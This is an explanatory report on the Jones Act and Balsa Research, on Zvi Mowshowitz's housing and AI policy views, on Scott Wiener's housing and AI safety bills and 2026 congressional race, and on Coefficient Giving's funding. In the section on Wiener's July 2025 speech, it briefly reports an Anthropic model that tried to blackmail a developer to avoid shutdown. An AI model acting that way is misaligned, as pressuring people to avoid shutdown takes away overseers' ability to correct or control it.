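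Coastal shipping has not disappeared, though. Balsa left out river barges, Great Lakes shipping and articulated tug barges, which are seagoing barges that a tug pushes from behind. Argus Media counts more than 150 such barges. They are popular in the United States partly because the law lets them sail with smaller crews than a ship of the same size, so Balsa left out one of the main ways shippers have adapted to high costs.

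Much of the remaining freight goes by truck, train or pipeline, or buyers import the goods instead. Olney compared shipments of the same good into the same state and found that domestic goods were less likely than imports to arrive by water. This is stronger evidence than the usual comparison with Europe, which moves far more freight by sea but also has a different coastline and different cities.

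According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, shipping crude oil from the Gulf Coast costs $5 to $6 a barrel to the northeastern United States but about $2 to eastern Canada, which is farther away. Puerto Rico had to buy propane from countries such as Chile because no Jones Act ship could carry it in bulk, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Hawaiian ranchers send cattle to the mainland in modified shipping containers or fly them to California on Boeing 747s.

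The law has also delayed clean energy. In 2023, the Danish company Ørsted cancelled Ocean Wind, a 2,200-megawatt wind project off New Jersey, after the only ship eligible to install its turbines fell behind schedule. Mowshowitz acknowledges that other regulations also made such projects difficult.

### What the law costs

The most careful estimate covers only oil products. In *Impacts of the Jones Act on U.S. Petroleum Markets*, Kellogg and Sweeney (2025) modeled 2018 and 2019 as if traders could have used any ship to move fuel from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast whenever the price difference exceeded the cost of transport. East Coast gasoline would have been 63 cents a barrel cheaper, or about 1.5 cents a gallon. Consumers would have gained $769 million a year and producers would have lost $367 million, for a net gain of about $400 million.

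A 2019 study by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, covered the whole economy and produced much larger figures. Its cautious scenario assumed that repeal would halve the capital cost of ships and so reduce domestic freight rates by 14.7 percent. In Mowshowitz's account, this would add as much as $40 billion a year in economic activity, or as much as $135 billion if freight rates fell by half. The Hawaii Free Press (2025) points out that these gains would arrive only after the economy had adjusted to repeal.

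The US International Trade Commission took a simpler approach and estimated how much extra people were paying to ship the goods that still went by water. It first estimated $3.6 billion to $9.8 billion, but had lowered this to $3.1 billion by 1993. Mowshowitz thinks this method misses most of the damage because it ignores the cargo that high prices drove away. Defenders of the law think it overstates the cost. Beason, Conner and colleagues question whether anyone can calculate the cost, since foreign ships in domestic trade would have to follow other American laws, perhaps including those on taxes, wages and immigration. That is a fair objection to estimates based on cheap foreign crews, but none of those laws would require ships to be built in America.

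Mowshowitz's guess is far higher than any of these. He supposes that Americans shipped 10 to 20 percent of their goods by water a century ago, compared with about 1 percent by value today. He attributes a quarter to half of the decline to people moving inland and most of the rest to the Jones Act, so he expects repeal to increase domestic shipping by five to ten times. He multiplies this by an industry-funded estimate that domestic shipping supports about $150 billion of economic output, which gives at least $750 billion a year, or about 3 percent of GDP.

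He rightly calls this an intuitive calculation rather than careful research. It makes little allowance for highways, railroads and pipelines, which would have taken cargo from ships under any law. It also counts freight that moves from truck to ship as new output, when the only gain is the saving on transport. He had already criticized the industry estimate for attributing all domestic shipping to the Jones Act.

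The size of the gain affects whether his compensation plan is affordable. Paying $2 million to each of the roughly 3,000 people who crew Jones Act ships would cost $6 billion, not counting any payments to shipyard workers. The net gain Kellogg and Sweeney found in oil products would take 15 years to cover that, while on the OECD's figures one year's gains would cover it several times over.

### The national-security defense

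Supporters defend the Jones Act mainly as preparation for war, when the United States might need ships, sailors and shipyards that no foreign government could withhold. The law makes domestic customers pay to keep them in business during peacetime. Supporters also want to keep rivals out of American waters. In May 2026, while the government was temporarily allowing foreign ships into the domestic trade, a vessel owned by the Chinese company COSCO carried asphalt from New Orleans to New Haven. The Lexington Institute's *American Seapower and the Jones Act* (2026) presents the voyage as a warning of what repeal would bring.

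Mowshowitz replies that the law has left few ships and sailors to call on in a war. The number of qualified American merchant sailors fell from about 25,000 in 1990 to fewer than 12,000 in 2017. According to Balsa Research, China had 4,055 large oceangoing ships on order at the end of 2025 and the United States had 15. South Korean yards will do most of the work on 12 of the American ships. Mowshowitz would rather the government pay for a reserve directly, as it already does with aircraft. Airlines promise planes and crews for emergencies in return for military business in peacetime, and the planes don't have to be American-made.

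These figures show that the industry declined under the Jones Act, but not that the law caused it. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, argues that American shipbuilding has been uncompetitive since the Civil War, when the rest of the world began to give up wooden ships. If so, a defender of the law could say the country might have no shipyards left without it. Mowshowitz accepts that repeal might not make American shipyards competitive. He thinks having ships is worth much more than building them, except in a long war that cut the country off from its allies' shipyards.

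*The US paper fleet* (Bazilian, Matisek and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 closing of the Strait of Hormuz, which about a fifth of the world's oil passes through, as the kind of emergency the Jones Act was meant for. But instead of relying on the Jones Act fleet during the war with Iran, the government waived the law on March 17 so that foreign ships could move fuel and other goods between American ports. It has extended the waiver three times, most recently until February 14, 2027 (Holland & Knight, *DHS Extends Jones Act Waiver For A 3rd Time*, 2026). Since August, foreign ships have needed permission for each voyage.

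Both sides say the waiver supports their case. Foreign ships brought more propane to Puerto Rico in 99 days than the island had received from the mainland in 2020–25, according to Grabow (2026), a longtime critic of the law at Cato. He thinks the demand was always there but the law kept it from being met. The Maritime Executive's *Study* reports that the consultancy Navigistics examined 78 of the foreign voyages and concluded that American vessels could have made them. Navigistics also found that none of them carried products the military could use, although the waiver was justified on national defense grounds.

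The Navigistics findings are a better argument against the waiver than against repeal. The president may need a shortage to justify an emergency exemption, but a refiner would have reason to charter a foreign ship whenever it was cheaper. That price advantage was uncertain during the war, when gCaptain reported an industry argument that high demand for tankers had made foreign ships more expensive than American ones. Refiners still chartered more than 60 foreign vessels in about two months, so some of them must have found it worthwhile. Analysts quoted in MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026) expected drivers to save pennies per gallon at most, which is consistent with Kellogg and Sweeney's 1.5 cents.

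### What Balsa has achieved

Balsa Research's *Current Thinking Around the Jones Act*, updated in April 2026, predicts that market forces and outside pressure will eventually bring the law down. When that happens, congressional staff will quickly need reliable evidence and a draft bill, and Balsa wants to have both ready. It doesn't lobby, and most of its money comes from readers of Mowshowitz's blog.

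Academic research is supposed to be central to this work, and the draft bill is meant to follow it. Balsa invited economists to propose a study of what would happen if Congress repealed the Jones Act, and raised money to get it into a leading journal. Mowshowitz wrote around the start of 2025 that Balsa had commissioned two studies. Neither appears in Balsa Research's *Publications*, the group's list of its own work, which does include the analysis of where ships go, the cost index and several submissions to the government.

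Balsa's clearest claim to have influenced policy concerns a different proposal. In February 2025, it learned that the Office of the US Trade Representative wanted 20 percent of American exports to travel on ships built and registered in the United States. Jennifer Chen, who manages Balsa's daily work, describes in *Springtime in DC for Balsa* how the group put aside some of its Jones Act work to oppose this. So few ships qualified that, by Balsa's calculation, the rule would have cut seaborne exports to about 2 percent of their existing volume. Balsa says that large industry coalitions had missed the problem. It testified in March, and the government later removed the worst provisions, but that doesn't prove that the testimony changed the outcome.

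Balsa Research can also work quickly. On January 8, 2026, maritime unions proposed that American-registered ships carry all crude oil imported from Venezuela. A week later, its *Assessing U.S.-Flag Fleet Capacity for Venezuelan Crude Oil Transport* (2026) reported that the country's international fleet had no crude oil carriers.

During the waiver, Balsa repeated its study of Jones Act ships and found that the foreign voyages had not affected those ships' operations. This is evidence against the fear that foreign competition would immediately put American crews out of work, but it covers only an exceptional period. A shipping company deciding whether to order a new vessel would care more about the next 25 years. The government issued the waiver because of a war, not because of anything Balsa published, and the Jones Act is still in force.

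### Federal housing policy and environmental review

Mowshowitz believes in "the housing theory of everything", the idea that expensive housing lies behind many other economic and social problems. In 2023 he thought reformers were doing well in cities and states but neglecting the federal government. Homeowners may agree that the country needs more homes and still oppose building them on their own street, so he wants to move decisions to a level of government where the general interest counts for more. Congress also has powers that cities lack, including influence over mortgages through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from banks.

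Balsa has published no housing research, and Congress has already acted without it by passing the ROAD to Housing Act, which became law on July 11, 2026. Its provisions include simpler federal environmental reviews for small housing projects, including some with five to 15 homes, according to *Key Environmental Review Reforms in the ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) from NAHB, the home builders' trade association. Mowshowitz was right that federal reform was possible, but it was less neglected than he thought.

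The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires those reviews. Federal agencies must study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents can sue if they think the study is inadequate. Mandelbaum (2026), in *Environmental Provisions of the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, sees signs of bipartisan hostility to NEPA in the new law, but the law's changes are modest compared with Mowshowitz's plan to replace the whole system.

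Under his plan, a project that now needs a full review would instead get an independent cost-benefit analysis, with a fixed deadline and a budget tied to the size of the project. A panel of the main interested groups would then vote on whether to approve it. People who suffered damage could still sue for compensation but couldn't stop construction.

Mowshowitz calls this a rough sketch, and he doesn't say who would sit on the panel or how many votes each group would get. People who might one day live in a new apartment building would be much harder to represent than its neighbors, and if the neighbors had a majority, they could block the building even when the analysis strongly favored it.

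### Two links between prosperity and AI policy

Mowshowitz told supporters in 2023 that this work would help create a world that is "better equipped to handle AI's challenges" and that "knows it can do sensible things". If Congress can't repeal a shipping law that benefits so few people, it will probably struggle to restrict AI companies with far more money. Repeal would give Congress practice and show voters that the government can fix an obvious mistake.

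He gives no evidence that success in one area carries over to another. The ROAD to Housing Act is an early, weak test. Congress passed this major housing law in July, but by late November it had neither paused advanced AI nor banned superintelligence. Four months is too short to settle the question, and the two issues have different opponents. Balsa predicts that outside pressure will end the Jones Act anyway. If so, its repeal would be little evidence of whether the country can choose sensible policies before it is forced to.

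The other link is only implicit in the 2023 update, where he puts housing at the heart of many people's "impoverished lived experiences". People worried about next month's rent have less attention to spare for distant risks than people with a secure home and enough money. This is plausible, but he offers no survey or historical comparison to support it. Concern about AI grew rapidly in September 2026, long before the new housing law could have made many homes cheaper, so people were probably reacting to AI itself. Prosperity clearly isn't enough to make people worry about AI, either, since Marc Andreessen is wealthy and considers building it a moral obligation.

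The two agendas may also conflict. Replacing NEPA would make it harder to stop a power plant or a data center, including one meant for training a dangerous model. Mowshowitz would address this by regulating the training directly.

### The limits on AI he supports

In the same 2023 update, Mowshowitz called for developers to register large data centers and any training run above a threshold such as 10^26 operations. Safety requirements would increase with a model's expected abilities. Governments could halt the training of a model likely to threaten human survival until people knew how to proceed safely. He wanted international agreements to extend these rules everywhere.

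He accepted that this would effectively ban the most capable open models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can remove such a model's safety training, and its developer can't take it back once thousands of people have copies. He thought the alternative would be worse for freedom, because putting dangerous abilities on every computer would "force the policing of every computer". Supporters of open models would call the restriction severe, and it is much stricter than the disclosure laws states have passed so far.

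In Rob Wiblin's interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, Mowshowitz said he wasn't part of the campaign group Pause AI, for practical reasons, but would be "really happy" if everyone paused. He saw almost no chance of that happening within six months. Wiblin asked why anyone should campaign for a pause when, by the time the public supported one, governments might be able to do something with fewer downsides, such as greatly expanding safety research. Mowshowitz replied that governments in a crisis use whatever plans are already available, so people have to prepare a "pause button" in advance. He would want one even if nobody intended to press it soon.

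Balsa has the same strategy for the Jones Act, but with a repeal bill instead of a pause. Mowshowitz's October 2025 defense of the call not to build superintelligence "right now" fits this strategy. His hopeful remark in September 2026 about the Sanders–Casar bill was a forecast, not an endorsement of a permanent ban. Balsa itself has stayed out of AI policy. Mowshowitz decided in 2023 that the field already had enough advocacy groups, and in November 2026 Balsa's home page listed shipping, environmental review and housing, but not AI.

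## Scott Wiener's housing laws and AI safety laws

Scott Wiener has passed major laws on both housing and AI, two subjects Mowshowitz writes about. Wiener, a Democrat, was elected to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in 2010 and to the state Senate in 2016. According to Mother Jones, researchers at the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt ranked him the state Senate's most effective member in 2023–24. He told the magazine that he looks for issues where he could improve people's lives and that other politicians aren't working on. Housing had few champions compared with gun safety, which already had plenty.

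### SB 79 and the bills that failed before it

In 2017 Brian Hanlon, the YIMBY founder who wanted state laws to overrule reluctant cities, planned for the state to legalize denser housing near busy transit stops and protect new homes from spurious lawsuits under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). Wiener agreed to sponsor a bill on housing near transit, SB 827. Berkeley's mayor called it a declaration of war, and a Los Angeles councilmember said it would make the west of the city look like Dubai. The bill died in its first committee hearing in 2018. KQED's *Scott Wiener vows to keep pushing on housing policy* quotes Wiener's complaint that California had decided "views and parking are more important than children having a home to live in".

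He tried again with SB 50, the More Homes Act, which he adjusted to win over a few more legislators. It was more popular but never passed the Senate. The defeats still helped other housing bills. While opponents fought Wiener, his colleague Nancy Skinner worked on bills that made it easier to add small second homes to existing lots. Skinner says her bills went unnoticed because people were focused on another senator's attempt to put a 25-story building next door. California has since permitted more than 80,000 of these homes.

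SB 79, which passed in September 2025, finally did what Hanlon had wanted near transit. It lets developers who follow the state's rules put up large apartment buildings within half a mile of busy train and bus stops, even where a city's zoning forbids them. It also removes many of the procedural objections that cities could use to stall a project.

The imaginary developer from earlier wanted to build 80 flats near a train station but could build only 40. If the state's rules allowed all 80, the cost of land would fall from $250,000 per flat to $125,000. A few months before SB 79 passed, Wiener and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks had also won a CEQA exemption for infill housing, meaning homes in existing neighborhoods, so both parts of Hanlon's plan became law in the same year. The exemption would spare the developer the two-year lawsuit, which had added another $40,000 per flat.

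Wiener made many concessions to pass the bill. He added protections for union labor so that the powerful building trades council wouldn't oppose him. The law exempts counties with fewer than 16 busy transit stops, including wealthy Marin County. In cities of fewer than 35,000 people, it applies only within a quarter mile of a stop, which reduces the affected land around each stop from about 500 acres to about 125. Even so, the bill passed four of its six committees by a single vote. It also passed the Senate by one vote, after a Republican from Bakersfield realized she hadn't voted yet.

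### SB 1047: testing and liability

Wiener took up AI because some of his constituents were building it. He discussed how this happened on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). People he trusted at AI labs and startups invited him to dinners and salons, where they told him that society was relying on promises the labs could break. He published an outline of a bill in 2023 and texted it to venture capitalists and technology executives, but hardly anyone replied. He introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024.

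Wiener's AI safety bill, SB 1047, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic dangers before release and be able to shut them down. A developer that skipped the tests could have been liable if a disaster followed, such as an attack on the power grid. Wiener said the bill required little more than all the large labs had already promised to do.

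Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, thought the bill covered much more than that. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, lists provisions that received little public attention. Data centers would have had to check their customers' identities, and a new regulator would have overseen a new industry of AI safety auditors. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and set up CalCompute, a public computing service for academics and startups that can't afford their own.

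The fiercest argument was over open models, which a developer can't switch off once people have downloaded them. Critics feared that nobody would release a powerful open model if they could be sued for a crime a stranger committed with it. Wiener amended both the shutdown rule and the provisions on open models, but most critics were still not satisfied.

### How his technology allies reacted

Money from technology and real estate had helped Wiener's career since his first campaign, and some opponents of SB 1047 had previously supported him. Ron Conway, a billionaire technology investor, was behind a committee that spent more than $173,000 on ads attacking Wiener's opponent in 2016, according to The Phoenix Project, a San Francisco activist group hostile to both men. In 2024, Conway apparently lobbied against the AI bill, according to Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, which drew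 partly on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill. Alexander also lists the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan among its influential opponents.

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the fight over the bill was "exceptionally painful" and that he has "supporters who are no longer supporters as a result". He didn't name them, so it is hard to know how many were housing allies. The industry was divided. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, Elon Musk and his company xAI supported it, and Anthropic took a more favorable view of it after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, also opposed the bill.

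The public was more favorable, although Wiener may overstate how much. He told Frazier and colleagues that support approached 80 percent, including in polling that supporters and opponents conducted together. Alexander reports a joint poll with 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against. Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, doubts that such polls mean much and compares them to asking people whether quasars will end the world. He has a point about the bill's details, which few voters can have studied, but people can want safety tests without knowing how a model works.

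The bill passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. People at an AI hacker house then held a veto party, where one guest said, "Thank god, AI is still legal," according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give people a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. Alexander finds this absurd, because the bill's opponents had been demanding that it leave small developers alone. He suspects that Newsom was returning a favor to Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021. The donation doesn't prove that, and the argument about small models is better than Alexander allows. He now expects training to become far cheaper, and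 a $100 million threshold would miss a dangerous model that a university could afford. But that supports lowering the threshold over time rather than having no law.

Alexander also argues that SB 1047 can't have been as destructive as its opponents claimed, because AI stocks rose only about 0.5 percent after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised prices by about a third of whatever damage investors expected. If they had expected the bill to cost these companies 3 percent of their value, the veto would have added only about 1 percent, which is easy to miss in a day's trading. The small price movement is decent evidence against predictions of ruin, but not against a smaller loss or harm to open models that large companies don't sell.

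### Did effective altruists steer him?

While SB 1047 was still in the legislature, Ball tried to explain on the news site Pirate Wires why an ambitious San Francisco politician would anger the technology industry. *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* blamed the "longstanding influence" of effective altruists, who had worked with Wiener on YIMBY initiatives for years. Ball pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded both YIMBY groups and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill. In his view, the center wrote the bill "in all but name". Its founder, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services to companies, though he gave up his stake after Pirate Wires reported on it.

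This is good evidence that the Center for AI Safety helped shape the bill, which supporters freely admit, but much weaker evidence that anyone used YIMBY work to win Wiener over on AI. A shared funder doesn't show that, and Ball doesn't identify anyone who did it. He is more convincing when he says that California's legislators believe Congress will never regulate technology and that the job therefore falls to them. Wiener says much the same, and in 2018 he wrote a state net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favoring some websites over others.

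Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, recounts on Astral Codex Ten that someone asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She hadn't known that states had senators, and she worked out what to say in the car. A few months later she heard that the senator, Wiener, had taken it to heart. Alexander adds that this can't have been the whole cause, since Wiener was also going to AI salons, and that many of the bill's specifics came from its three co-sponsors. These were the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted CalCompute.

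The two accounts agree that people worried about AI persuaded Wiener and that some of them helped write his bill. Advocates often do this, and Hanlon had helped draft SB 827 in the same way. The accounts disagree over whether these advocates captured Wiener or convinced him. His later behavior fits the second description better, because he kept working on AI after it had lost him supporters and settled for a weaker law than the Center for AI Safety had wanted.

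### The actors who backed SB 1047

In the final weeks of the fight, Encode Justice recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union. In his Hyperdimensional essay, published the day after the veto, Ball complains that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk. Some dismissed the possibility and supported the bill anyway. He thinks they would support anything that "hurts AI", simply because they dislike AI.

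Their motives differed. Alexander concedes that the union's letter to Newsom seemed to be mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, which SB 1047 did nothing to prevent. But the signers of a later open letter showed more interest in human extinction, and a few people in show business had worried about it for years. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt is a longtime effective altruist.

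Ball's larger fear was that this would change what the AI safety movement wanted. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had wondered in public whether the movement should join a "popular front" behind one big bill that also dealt with unions' complaints, disinformation and AI ethics. Ball expected each new ally to add another demand, resulting in rules for every use of AI. He compares this to having to file paperwork with the government whenever you want to do something new with a computer. He regards AI safety advocates as natural supporters of technology and science who are wary of heavy state intervention, and he didn't want to lose them to an "unholy alliance".

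Someone who dislikes new technology in general may reliably vote against an AI company, but could easily fail to support a nuclear plant or an apartment tower. This matters especially to people who want more building as well as limits on AI, because a movement that depends on such allies may find it awkward to campaign for more building.

Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into parts and seeking agreement on audits, whistleblower protections or transparency. Alexander replied that Wiener had already weakened the bill, and that the industry had ignored the concessions and lied about what was left. He had been surprised by sympathetic articles in two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, though he acknowledged that the author of the *Jacobin* piece was an effective altruist. He thought safety advocates should compare the deals that Ball and the socialists offered and take the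 better one.

### SB 53: disclosure instead of liability

California followed Ball's advice more closely than Alexander's. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had campaigned against SB 1047. While the group worked, Wiener introduced SB 53 with only the two least controversial parts of the old bill, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. He added transparency rules after the group recommended them. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

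Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 was a liability law and SB 53 is a transparency law. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety policies, although they can redact trade secrets. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish only a summary. Developers must also report dangerous incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unlike earlier law, the whistleblower rules protect employees who report something dangerous even if it is legal.

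SB 53 dropped the required testing, the shutdown rule, the liability for skipping tests, the audits and the identity checks at data centers. Frazier and his co-host, Alan Rozenshtein, noticed that a company might be able to comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. Wiener confirmed this but expects few companies to try it, because the public reaction would be so bad. His prediction is plausible for a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but less so for one whose owner welcomes controversy.

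| | SB 79 | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Became law in 2025 | Vetoed in 2024 | Became law in 2025 |
| Who has to obey | Cities with busy transit stops | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers, with lighter rules below $500 million in revenue |
| Main rule | Allow large apartment buildings | Test models and be able to shut them down | Publish safety policies and report dangerous incidents |

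The industry reacted far more calmly this time. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Wiener had also lost twice on transit housing before winning with a bill that kept his central idea but covered a smaller area. SB 53, by contrast, dropped his central idea on AI, which was to require developers to test dangerous models.

### Why Wiener supports both

Wiener came closest to explaining why he supports both housing deregulation and AI safety laws in a July 2025 speech, which Capitol Weekly's *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025) published in full. He began with AI, saying it could speed up drug development and make farms more productive, but he mentioned an Anthropic model that had tried to blackmail a developer to avoid being shut down. He said governments had ignored the risks of social media until it was "pretty much too late", and he wanted to act earlier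 with AI.

Someone then asked Wiener about his CEQA reforms, which had also exempted advanced manufacturing. Opponents feared that residents of poor neighborhoods would have no power to stop factories from being built there. "This is why we can't have nice things in California," Wiener replied. He said the state makes it impossible to do anything good because something bad might happen, adding, "We legislate for the worst case scenario." He blamed this habit for the housing shortage and for California producing less clean energy than Texas or Florida, smaller states whose governments deny climate change.

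An opponent of SB 1047 could have used almost the same words about AI. Wiener made both arguments within half an hour and didn't try to reconcile them. The usual argument for treating AI as an exception is that an AI catastrophe would be far larger than the harm from a bad factory and harder to undo, but Wiener mostly argued from the record of social media.

Wiener's complaint about CEQA suggests that he objects to giving every opponent a chance to delay builders, rather than to rules that builders can read in advance and follow. He says anyone with enough money for a lawyer can delay a project for five years. His examples include a food bank in Alameda, a child care center in Napa and 500 apartments that a developer wanted to build on a parking lot in downtown San Francisco. The exemption for factories applies only on industrial land, and the factories still need the usual permits from cities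 and environmental agencies.

SB 53 fits this well. A developer publishes its policy and can continue its work, and a worried neighbor can't sue to stop it. SB 1047 fits less well, because nobody could have known in advance which tests a court would consider good enough. Neither bill required permission to train a model, so Wiener belongs with the weak form of the combined position.

Wiener has also given more personal reasons. According to Mukherjee's summary of another podcast interview, Wiener's family fled violence and repression, and he saw people die during the AIDS crisis because the government failed to act. This helps explain why he distrusts a government that does nothing about a new danger. A city that refuses to allow homes is also, in a sense, failing to act, although Mukherjee doesn't report Wiener making that connection.

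Both sets of laws also move decisions to Sacramento. In housing, Wiener takes power from cities because they neglect people who would like to move in. Rozenshtein told him that, by similar logic, Congress should regulate AI, since a frontier model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better, but he wasn't willing to wait for one. Congress still hadn't passed a general data privacy law in 2025, seven years after California passed its own.

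### Criticism from the San Francisco left

Wiener would count as quite left-wing in most of the country, but in San Francisco he is a moderate, and many progressives there distrust him. The Phoenix Project describes YIMBY as a clever name for a "lucrative partnership between the real estate and tech industries". In *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026), the local news site 48 Hills called him a "corporate Democrat" backed by both industries.

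Aaron Peskin, the former supervisor who thinks cheap credit and public money get homes built, told Mother Jones that Wiener had overridden decisions local governments had made for a century without producing the tens of thousands of affordable homes he promised. Wiener cites a University of California, Berkeley report that credits one of his laws with thousands of below-market homes built or approved, but he admits that SB 79 will need years to make a measurable difference. According to Mother Jones, the laws allowing granny flats have so far produced more homes than any of Wiener's own, though Skinner gives him some credit for those laws too.

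The complaint about money is harder to reconcile with his record on AI, because Wiener accepted donations from technology investors and then wrote a bill that many of them hated. Progressives can reply that the industry could live with the version that became law, and that he never seriously threatened its growth. In October 2026 the Phoenix Project was still complaining that much of his campaign money came from "local tech moguls", so he evidently didn't lose all his tech donors over SB 1047.

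### The 2026 campaign for Congress

Wiener announced his run for Pelosi's seat on October 22, 2025, and AI safety supporters began raising money for him that day. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, called him and Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, the two biggest legislative champions for AI safety in the country, and noted that they had entered congressional races two days apart.

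Housing remained central to Wiener's campaign. In March he presented a platform combining huge spending proposals with cuts to red tape, according to CalMatters' *Scott Wiener passed laws making it easier to build in California*. Union construction workers stood beside him, along with YIMBYs who had supported him since he was a supervisor.

Wiener took 41 percent of the vote in the June primary, according to preliminary results in Rodríguez's *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (2026). Connie Chan, a progressive supervisor with labor support and Pelosi's endorsement, came second with about 29 percent and faced him again in November. Ballotpedia's *Two Democratic candidates running in the general election* (2026) reports that they took opposing sides on housing. They differed less on AI. Pho's *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*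 (2026) found that both wanted to restrict it but disagreed about how. Wiener's campaign also released a chatbot that mocked Chan, and 48 Hills' *Wiener’s attacks on Chan backfire, badly* (2026) called the chatbot racist and sexist.

In October, Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety laws, reportedly put another $3 million toward supporting Wiener. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reports that this could be more than Chan's entire campaign had raised, excluding spending by outside groups. "AI-funded" refers to Anthropic, which provided about half of Public First Action's $80 million. But Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed a restriction that neither organization had disclosed. If the restriction covers everything Anthropic gave, the $3 million must have come from other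 donors.

AI groups on both sides had spent more than $50 million by June with little success, according to Fortune (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Bores lost after a rival group, whose funders included Andreessen and OpenAI's president, spent over $8 million against him.

Wiener won, and Chan conceded on November 4, when he led 55 percent to 44 with about 57 percent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. She expected the gap to narrow. The $3 million probably didn't decide the race, because he had already beaten her by about 12 points in June, months before the money arrived.

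In his victory statement, Wiener promised to build "the millions of homes we need" and to let people, not "massive corporations", decide what works for the country, "including on AI" (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, expects the new Democratic majority to be ready to regulate AI comprehensively, but questions how much influence a first-term member will have. One of Wiener's first tests may be a bill that, like the draft Great American AI Act, would override state AI laws. He told Frazier and colleagues in 2025 that he would welcome a federal law, as long as it wasn't a "watered-down" one that also stopped states from acting.

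## Coefficient Giving: one funder for housing reform and AI safety

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funded some of the groups behind Scott Wiener's housing bills and some of those behind his AI bills. It chooses causes and makes grants on behalf of wealthy donors. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Besides housing and AI, it funds malaria prevention, efforts to reduce lead poisoning and campaigns for better treatment of farm animals.

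### How the two programs began

Both programs date from 2015. That August, Open Philanthropy gave $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute for work on reducing AI risk, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, which copies the grant record. In June 2016, Open Philanthropy made a grant to the California Renters Legal Advocacy and Education Fund (CaRLA), which used lawsuits and advocacy to fight barriers to housing in the San Francisco Bay Area.

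Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, made some of the first housing grants. He recalls in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that many academics already blamed zoning for high housing costs, but almost nobody was organizing to change it. A few small grants to CaRLA, California YIMBY and the first national YIMBY conference made Open Philanthropy the movement's biggest funder.

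Later housing grants were still fairly small. CaRLA received $340,000 over two years in 2019, according to Longterm Wiki's *California Renters Legal Advocacy and Education Fund*. It later changed its name to CalHDF and received another $440,000 in November 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Housing Policy Reform"*. A related group, YIMBY Law, received $180,000 in June 2024.

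The AI program also started with small grants, because the field had few researchers and little agreement about what to do. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by some students connected to Stanford. The project, now called MATS, had five fellows in its first official cohort. It now trains about 100 people at a time for careers in AI safety and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work in the field full-time.

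The AI program then grew far larger than the housing program. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy combined its housing and innovation grants into a new Abundance and Growth Fund, which could also support permitting reform and faster clinical trials. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) says that Good Ventures promised half the money and that other donors, including Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, matched it. The AI program became Navigating Transformative AI that October, although Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says that the "vast majority" of the work it funded was still about catastrophic risk.

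| Program | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Housing reform | 2015 to March 2025 | Almost $27 million |
| Innovation policy | 2021 to March 2025 | Over $20 million |
| Abundance and Growth Fund | Three years from March 2025 | At least $120 million promised |
| AI safety and governance | 2015 to early 2025 | Over $450 million |
| Technical AI safety only | 2025 | $157 million |

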